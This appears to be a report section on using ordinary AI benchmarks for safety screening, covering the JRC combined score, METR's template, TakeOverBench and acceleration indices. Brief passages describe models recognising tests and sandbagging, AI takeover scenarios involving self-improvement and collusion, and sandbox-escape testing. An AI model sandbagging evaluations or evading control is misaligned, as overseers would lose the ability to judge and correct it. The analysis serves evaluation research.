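By April, three of the five benchmarks were again used only to measure performance. The September card still covers three other versions of SWE-bench, but not SWE-bench Verified. The card's chapter on catastrophic risk still includes VCT and the Dyno challenge.

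The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI also retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material, because recent models had saturated them. Google DeepMind's published safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from its own private tests.

Ordinary science benchmarks may still be worth checking. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its automated biology tests might miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. The performance chapter of the same card includes newer tests of bioinformatics, protein design and organic chemistry, and Mythos 5.1 leads on most of Anthropic's life-science tests. But Anthropic based its judgement about weapons on other tests and on specialists' opinions. Using the ordinary benchmarks for safety as well would mean considering whether a jump in their scores should trigger a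 closer look, even if the specialised scores barely moved.

### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

Failing a test of a simpler, necessary ability rules out the dangerous ability that depends on it, while passing leaves the question open. Probability makes the difference more exact. Let P(D) be an assessor's estimate, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and let P(S) be the estimate that it has the simpler one. If the test measures the simpler ability perfectly, then

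P(D | fail) = 0 and P(D | pass) = P(D) / P(S).

An assessor who starts with a 5% estimate of danger and gives the model a 50% chance of passing would raise that estimate to 10% after a pass. If the assessor had been 95% sure of a pass, the estimate would rise only to about 5.3%. Once every new model passes an easy test, an assessor therefore learns almost nothing from another pass, although a surprising failure would still be informative.

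The kernel task shows how an assessor could use a benchmark to rule out a danger. With Anthropic's standard software for running code and using tools, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, just short of the mark for eight hours of work. The assessor could reason that a model able to replace Anthropic's researchers would reach that mark, so Opus 4.6 could not replace them.

The argument was valid but had a false premise. With experimental software around it, the same model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well past the forty-hour mark. Opus 4.6 may still have been unable to replace a researcher, but the 190-fold score was not good evidence of that.

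Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give a more extreme example from hacking. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound.

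The paper itself qualifies this conclusion for misuse by people. An assessor only needs to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. A company with more expertise than the attacker, and with access to a version of the model without safeguards, might do this well enough to rule out misuse by amateurs. It is much harder to rule out misuse by a government, or by anyone if the model's weights are public. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

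Refusals can also lower a score, as they did on several of Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1.

Ruling out a dangerous capability because a model lacks a simpler ability also fails if the simpler ability turns out to be unnecessary. Anthropic concedes that a model might greatly accelerate AI research through a few narrow skills, without being able to replace most of Anthropic's researchers. It considers this unlikely and expects that its staff would notice.

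An example of the opposite inference is concluding that Mythos Preview gives people expert help in making a virus because it scored more than twice the experts' average on VCT. Anthropic examined this more directly by giving 12 biologists with doctoral-level training up to 16 hours with the model to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders then checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure.

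The procedures contained 4.3 such mistakes on average, and none was complete. A separate group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the newer model probably helped more, though the groups were small. Anthropic's threshold was fewer than 1.8. The quiz score accurately measured knowledge, but not whether that knowledge was enough to get a person through the whole procedure.

Knowledge is also only one of the factors that determine whether a model contributes to harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to extract harmful help, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their resistance, and the more resistant models did not give less usable answers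 when they did comply. A language model graded the answers and gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale. It ranked the answers much as the experts did, so the results are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

A high score can establish a danger if the test requires the model to perform the dangerous act. Mythos Preview, for example, found unknown flaws in real browsers, but it remained unclear how far this ability extended. In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak defences, however, and the model failed a similar test on a simulated industrial system. It also found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment for running software.

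OpenAI tightened its internal security when it determined that Astra might reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, without waiting for confirmation. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that internal tests had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The September system card later stated that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

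### TakeOverBench

The companies in these examples each assessed their own models. TakeOverBench is a public website that collects scores from existing benchmarks and links them to ways AI might escape human control. The campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory announced it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. They started from the nine dangerous capabilities in *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, looked through dozens of public benchmarks, and chose those they considered most rigorous and relevant.

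TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page uses Cybench for hacking, MLE-bench for AI development and VCT for biological weapons. Other pages describe four takeover scenarios and the capabilities each requires. In one, AI improves itself rapidly until people can't control it, and TakeOverBench lists AI development as the only capability needed. In another, several AI systems in powerful positions collude. That would take long-term planning, political strategy and situational awareness, which includes a model recognising when someone is testing it.

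Some benchmarks are much more closely linked to their capabilities than others. MLE-bench measures part of the work of AI development fairly directly. The site uses ForecastBench for political strategy, but ForecastBench tests how well a model predicts events, and predicting an election is different from influencing one. The overview page has no benchmark for deception, one of the nine capabilities.

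TakeOverBench says it chose Cybench over alternatives such as Google DeepMind's capture-the-flag challenges because Cybench concentrates on security, researchers cite it often, and its leaderboard includes recent models. These are sensible reasons for tracking progress with public data, but they don't show that the score predicts successful attacks.

Public scores can also be badly out of date. TakeOverBench listed a six-month-old score of 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the best Cybench result. Anthropic's result for Mythos Preview was 100%, though on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The benchmarks for chemical weapons, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) had gone 13 months without a new top score. TakeOverBench prominently displays how old its top scores are, which at least warns readers not to treat them as current.

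*Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the site's launch post, asks how far we are from an AI takeover. Readers can see that a score on the site is rising, but not yet how much further it would have to rise before a takeover scenario became possible. In a reply to a comment on the post, the site's creators acknowledged that researchers have hardly analysed these scenarios scientifically. Only after such analysis could anyone decide where the red line for each capability lies, and whether an existing benchmark can detect a model crossing it.

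Another commenter worried that careless developers would train their models to raise the scores on the site. One of the creators replied that companies mostly pursue commercially valuable skills, while many of the benchmarks measure skills that are dangerous but not very valuable, such as making biological weapons. This lack of commercial interest is a problem for dual-purpose evaluation, because companies have little reason of their own to measure such skills, and there may be no existing score to use. Developers run VCT because of their safety concerns, and it does little to sell a model. In contrast, companies want to excel at coding and AI engineering anyway. Existing performance scores are therefore likely to be most plentiful for automated research and the software side of hacking, and scarcest for weapons and self-proliferation.

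## Can common benchmarks decide which models need closer testing?

Full biology trials and expert hacking tests on every new model would cost too much, so evaluators have to choose which models get them. Common benchmarks can help them choose, even when no score would show that a model is safe. Benchmarks are fairly good for identifying the most capable models overall, but worse for finding a model with one dangerous skill and otherwise ordinary results. A badly run benchmark test can also lead evaluators to pass over a model that should be a high priority for closer testing.

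Hobbhahn and colleagues describe a detailed method in their report for the JRC. They also published scores for 33 models, so anyone can run the screen and see which models pass.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that the field already accepts. They suggest more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons as rough signs of acceptance. Each test should measure general ability or a skill that the other tests don't cover. The questions should be public if developers test their own models, though a regulator could keep some hidden as a check.

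A benchmark also has to distinguish strong models from one another. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. They would also limit each benchmark to $1,000 and three days' work, but a regulator could use a fixed sample of an expensive one instead of dropping it.

The proposed set therefore includes 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and a smaller version of MLE-bench. The other four tests take few resources to run: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (an especially hard subset of GPQA), MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The worked example uses only these four, so it leaves out the two tests that most resemble real software and research work.

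Microsoft already screens its own models in a similar way. It runs general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering as an early warning, and assesses dangerous capabilities separately and in more depth. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps these two stages. An earlier version, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed only benchmarks on which the best models typically scored below 70%. None of the four tests in the JRC example would have qualified, since their top scores ranged from 71.7% on GPQA-diamond to 97.0% on HumanEval. These high scores matter less if the regulator sets its threshold well below them, because a screen only has to separate models near the threshold.

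### Turning four scores into one

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis. On a chart with one axis for each of two benchmarks and a dot for each model, the dots form a stretched cloud, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The first principal component is the line along the cloud's longest direction. A model's position on that line is a single number that keeps as much as possible of the difference between models. The same calculation works with four benchmarks.

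The regulator first standardises the scores, so that a benchmark with widely spread results does not dominate. For each benchmark *i*, it subtracts the average score *m* from the model's score *x* and divides by the spread *s*. It then multiplies by the benchmark's weight *c* in the first component and adds up the results:

Score = Σ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

The averages, spreads and weights stay fixed once the regulator has its table of models, so the formula reduces to:

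Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The formula takes each benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The four weights are almost equal before each is divided by the spread of the models' scores on that benchmark. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each percentage point counts for more. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model a score of zero.

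The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example:

3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The reported score is 0.99, and the difference comes from rounding the multipliers. Scores can be above 1 or below 0. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 3.11, and the weakest model scored −3.96.

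The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores. It would account for only about 25% if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across 77 models on a different set of benchmarks. They also used simple benchmark scores and the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. These findings are some reason to use quick tests in place of more laborious ones for a first screen.

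Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, such as a plain average of the four scores. In their table, the average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. The choice of benchmarks and reference model therefore seems to matter more than the statistical method.

### Running the three-step screen

Most models don't need all the tests. In the proposed screen, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass take the other benchmarks and receive a combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues give these cut-offs as examples that a regulator would adjust.

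Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first step. If a model has to reach both cut-offs to pass the second step, 11 pass, and 9 of these match or exceed GPT-4o's combined score. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Above the threshold |
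| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Sets the threshold |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Out at step 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.49 | Out at step 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 | Out at step 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | Out at step 1 |

The early steps save a lot of work, since 19 models need only one test. They also don't change the result on this table, because every model they exclude has a combined score below GPT-4o's.

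But the score for DeepSeek-R1 is badly wrong. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In the JRC run, it kept using up its allowance of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) before it submitted an answer, and it came 31st out of 33. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA-diamond. With those scores, R1 would have needed only about 40% on each of the other two tests to rank above GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, scored 66% and 88% on them.

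Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose this failure and call their example a proof of concept that a real regulator would have to carry out much more rigorously. Still, the staged design would have made the mistake hard to notice. R1's 7.1% on GPQA-diamond is an obvious sign that something went wrong, because guessing among four answers would give about 25%. But a regulator following the three steps would have stopped at R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, a believable score for a weak model, and never seen the GPQA-diamond result.

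The proposed test instructions might not have prevented the error either, because they don't set a token allowance. Under them, developers would let the model reason step by step, give it no worked examples, and run most of the tests three times. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to report how many questions went unanswered, and by rejecting any run with too many.

R1 also exposes a weakness in the argument that ordinary tools are enough for comparing models. The argument works only if those tools hold every model back by about the same amount. A token limit that suits a model with short answers can sharply lower the score of one that reasons at length. The setup can also have a very large effect on agent tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools used in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark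 and colleagues, 2025), and 62.2% with the best public setup.

### How far to trust the ranking

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether their ranking stayed similar when the data changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Tau equals 1 if every pair is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

When they removed any one of the four benchmarks, tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. A tau of 0.91 means about 23 of the 528 pairs swapped order. Removing two benchmarks lowered tau to between 0.80 and 0.88. They also recalculated the weights after removing models at random, and tau still averaged 0.81 with three models left.

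The order of the models therefore depends little on the exact weights, but a screen also has to place each model correctly above or below a threshold. Mistral Large fell just short of GPT-4o, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. If random noise typically shifted each of its four scores by 2.5 points, the smallest amount Hobbhahn and colleagues tested, Mistral Large would cross a fixed threshold about one time in three. To allow for this, a regulator could also send models just below the threshold for closer testing.

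These checks would not have revealed the error in R1's GPQA-diamond score. The score was 64 points too low, far outside the noise they tested, and removing other models would not correct it.

The checks also do not compare the ranking with any measure of danger. Pimpale, Hobbhahn and colleagues come a little closer by testing whether a general score predicts results on a benchmark that did not contribute to it. Across 38 models, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 when they predicted from training compute and 14.6 from release date. A general score is therefore a better guide to an untested ability than training compute. But the benchmarks they predicted were ordinary tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

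Pimpale and colleagues also forecast progress in hacking, using release dates and users' ratings of chatbots instead of the combined benchmark score. They thought models would most likely reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, even with the best available tools. By April of that year, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it. This was at the early end of the forecast's range, and they had warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they predicted. One missed forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test models' hacking ability directly.

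The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different way of measuring AI abilities, raises a more basic objection. Principal component analysis finds the abilities on which the models in the table differ. An ability that almost all of them lack, such as a dangerous skill that has just appeared in one model, barely affects the result. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task demands. This would make a model's profile depend less on which other models are in the table, although someone would still have to include tasks that require the dangerous skill.

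Even within a single field, one score can miss much of the variation in results. *BenchScope* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to two coding benchmarks. The first component accounted for 50.5% of the variation on SWE-bench Verified, but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench. A regulator interested in one coding skill, such as finding security flaws, would learn much less from an overall score on BigCodeBench than from one on SWE-bench Verified.

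### Adding a second trigger

In the companion report, Vanschoren, who also worked on the JRC scoring method, proposes adding safety benchmarks to it. A model could then face stricter rules because of its general capability or because a safety test revealed a harmful propensity. The aim is to catch models that are dangerous even though they are less capable than frontier models.

The proposal has two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model is tested on cheap capability benchmarks, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations with users. A model that stays below the capability threshold and shows no warning signs in the quick tests generally needs no further safety testing. Models that exceed the threshold go on to the second tier, as do models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, regardless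 of their capability. The second tier has more rigorous tests for cyberattacks, weapons and other specific risks.

This would catch a weak model that manipulates people, provided the quick test works. It could still miss the kind of model that motivates the proposal, a weak general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Tests for weapons and hacking come only in the second tier, which such a model may never reach. The exception for sensitive uses does not help much, because it depends on the use the developer intends, and an attacker would use the model for something else. Adding one short biology test and one short hacking test to the first tier would close most of this gap without adding much testing.

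The quick tests are also the least mature part of the plan. Vanschoren describes benchmarks for both manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. The main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete half of the time. It measures capability, so it would tend to flag the same models as the first trigger. To flag different models, a test would have to measure what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave.

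### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. It lets such a company rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set limit on every general benchmark, such as MMLU, MATH and HumanEval.
- It scores below a set limit on every cheap benchmark for a dangerous capability.
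- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions is not met, the company must start full testing for dangerous capabilities and adopt stronger security and safeguards where the results show they are needed.

METR leaves the limits blank but gives scores for comparison. One of the biology tests it suggests is LAB-Bench's error-fixing questions, on which GPT-4o scored 57.4% and experts scored 79%. METR advises setting the limit well below both experts and the leading models of early 2024. It also suggests tests of finding security flaws and writing code.

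The JRC method rules out further testing for a model that does badly on one early benchmark, while METR's template does so only if the model does badly on all of them. If we apply the JRC cut-offs for MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5 to the same 33 models, the JRC rule leaves 11 after two steps, while METR's rule would send 20 for closer testing. One of the 20 is Llama 2 7B, whose score of 73.3% on MATH level 5 looks like an error, since it scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro.

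METR's rule protects better against a mistake on one benchmark, but it takes more work. It would not have prevented the error with R1, because the token problem had spoiled all three scores. METR also recommends reading transcripts of agent tests to look for simple failures. Doing the same for question-and-answer tests would probably have revealed R1's unfinished answers within minutes.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 leading developers' published safety policies and found that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, heavily emphasize numerical benchmarks.

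### Comparing a new model with an old one

A developer that has already examined one model closely can use it as a reference for the next by running the same benchmarks on both. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. The result is favourable if the new model is less capable than one that was safe enough to release without special safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that needed safeguards and the developer applies the same ones again. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5.

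This comparison has an advantage over the JRC threshold because someone has studied the reference model's dangers, whereas the JRC threshold used GPT-4o only as a convenient marker of general ability. The tests can also be more directly related to the risk. The Forum suggests LAB-Bench and WMDP for biology and SWE-bench for autonomous work, together with general tests such as GPQA. A developer can finish the comparison within days.

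The comparison depends on the quality of the earlier assessment and on how closely the two test runs match. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use the same prompts for both models, check for contamination (test questions in the training data), and find out whether a low score reflects a refusal rather than a lack of ability. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low results, which is the safeguard in these proposals most likely to have caught R1.

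The Forum accepts that a new model may score modestly higher than the reference model without a deeper assessment, if both are far from a dangerous level. Over several releases, these small increases could add up. If each model may score three points higher than the last, the fifth could score 15 points above the one that experts examined. METR's template avoids most of this drift by measuring from the last model that received a full evaluation. It calls for a new full evaluation once a model uses four times as much effective training compute as that model, and at least every six months.

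According to the Forum, developers typically exempt models from even this comparison if they expect them to remain well below the frontier on benchmarks such as GPQA, and treat this as sufficient evidence of lower risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, concluding that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The two positions are compatible if developers take a low score to mean that closer testing can wait, not that the model is harmless.

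### How a dangerous model could get through

A screen can miss a dangerous model even when every score is accurate. How often this happens depends on how closely general capability correlates with danger, which nobody has measured well. For a rough estimate, suppose capability and danger both follow a bell curve across models, and we want to catch the most dangerous tenth. The JRC screen selected 9 of 33 models (27%), and METR's rule would select 20 of them (61%).

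| Correlation between capability and danger | Dangerous models missed when 27% get closer testing | Dangerous models missed when 61% get closer testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 12% | Less than 1% |
| 0.5 | About 38% | About 10% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be high for this kind of measurement, the stricter selection would miss about one dangerous model in eight. If the true correlation is nearer 0.5, a regulator would have to test most models to miss no more than a tenth of the dangerous ones. The regulator could improve the correlation by choosing different benchmarks for each danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the scores that predict biological risk may differ from those that predict hacking.

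The clearest case of low correlation is a narrowly trained model. A company could train a modest model on large amounts of biological data without improving its mathematics or programming, so its combined JRC score would hardly change. METR's third condition covers this case without any test, since the company knows what data it used. The Forum likewise says that specialised models may need closer examination even if their training used little computing power.

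A dangerous model can also escape closer testing because the threshold has risen. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating it every six months, because the EU's definition refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. By July 2025, they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The published table includes neither, but if o1-preview, which it does include, set the threshold, only two of the nine selected models would remain. A rising threshold makes sense for finding the most advanced models, but a model that can help build a weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. METR's template uses a fixed reference point, the frontier of early 2024, which is better for finding dangerous models but would eventually send almost every new model for full testing.

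The model may also recognise the test and deliberately score low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly identify evaluations and behave differently in them. A developer might want a low score too, to avoid stricter rules, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose some measures against this. Either kind of sandbagging is especially harmful in a screen, because models that score low are not tested further.

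Finally, a model can become more dangerous after it passes the screen, because users find better prompts and build better tools, sometimes within months of its release. The Forum adds that an attacker could combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details, when neither could do the whole job alone. A developer can repeat the screen with newer tools, but the result comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

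## Can combined benchmark scores show when progress becomes dangerous?

Besides screening individual models, researchers combine benchmark scores to track how fast models in general are improving. They do this partly because AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. Combined scores are fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but they are much less useful for explaining why, and nobody has established a score at which progress becomes dangerous.

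### Putting different tests on one scale

One benchmark cannot track progress for long, since most saturate within one to three years. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), described in its *Overview*. The ECI can rate a model that lacks scores on some benchmarks, whereas the JRC formula works only if every model has scores on the same four.

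The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. With a slope α for each benchmark, the formula is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ability and difficulty affect the predicted score only through their difference, so Epoch has to fix the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

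Benchmarks can be compared in difficulty when some of the same models have been tested on them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts one version of GPT-5 mini at 142.0. That version scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. If we assume a slope of 0.3 for both tests, the formula gives the contest a difficulty of 137.7 and FrontierMath a difficulty of 146.8. It also predicts that the weaker GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, will score 8% on FrontierMath, which matches its real score.

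Now take two imaginary models that have no test in common.

| Model | Test taken | Score | Estimated ability | Predicted score on the other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mock contest | 60% | 139.1 | 9% on FrontierMath |
| B | FrontierMath | 30% | 144.0 | 87% on the mock contest |

Model B is about five points more capable, although its score is only half as high.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the combined score to an IQ score. A value of 144 means nothing by itself, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. Assumptions that stretch the upper part of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration.

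The estimates are also least certain for the strongest models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them. Scores near the maximum make the estimates less precise too. In a simplified model described in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 95% put a hypothetical new AI model at 176, give or take 4, while a lower score would have put it at 161.6, give or take 0.75.

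Even so, the best score on the public index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each coding task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Faster growth in this general index is therefore weak evidence that models are improving faster at biology.

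### Anthropic's search for a change of pace

Anthropic built its own version of the index, called AECI. It used AECI in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview to look for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It drew one straight line through the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another through the scores after that date. A steeper second line would mean faster progress.

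| Where the second line starts | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice of starting point more than doubles the apparent acceleration. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so the steeper line reflects one large jump over a short time. Neither ratio is much help in predicting how fast the next model will improve.

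Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was closer to the trend. On a slightly different trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the expected score, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or about one month ahead. Mythos Preview may have been an exception, perhaps because it was a larger model. But Opus 4.7 came out just nine days later, too soon to benefit much from any help that Mythos Preview gave researchers.

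Anthropic attributed the jump to the work of its human researchers and did not publish the details. In an informal poll, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic cautioned that such quick estimates were unreliable, and thought AI would have to make staff roughly 40 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress.

### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

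By November the evidence for sustained acceleration was stronger. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

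The public part of the argument relies on AECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

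METR also had access to the scores of unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

A benchmark index can't identify what caused an acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause,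 which is the most important part of the argument.

The threshold in Anthropic's safety framework depends on both the pace of progress and its cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Earlier in the year, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 fell short of the threshold, partly because no such doubling had occurred. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends from below two to above it, so the index could not show whether the threshold had been reached even if everyone accepted METR's view of the cause.

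Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold.
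3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10-fold.

By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold productivity gain. That is enough to double the rate of progress by Cotra's estimate, but far short of the 40-fold gain Anthropic had suggested in the spring. The gap between the two estimates is a good reason to measure progress directly, because nobody knows how to convert a productivity survey into a rate of progress.

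METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

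### Using pretraining loss as a speed limit

If progress is too fast, developers could agree to slow down, and they would then need a measure for deciding when to stop. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss. Like a dual-purpose evaluation, it is attractive because developers already track it closely, though they rarely publish it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. To measure its loss, researchers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

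Loss = −average of ln(*p*)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity, the term used in OpenAI's proposal, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the second model would have a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. ECI showed no comparable change, so how much AI progress has accelerated depends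 heavily on what one measures.

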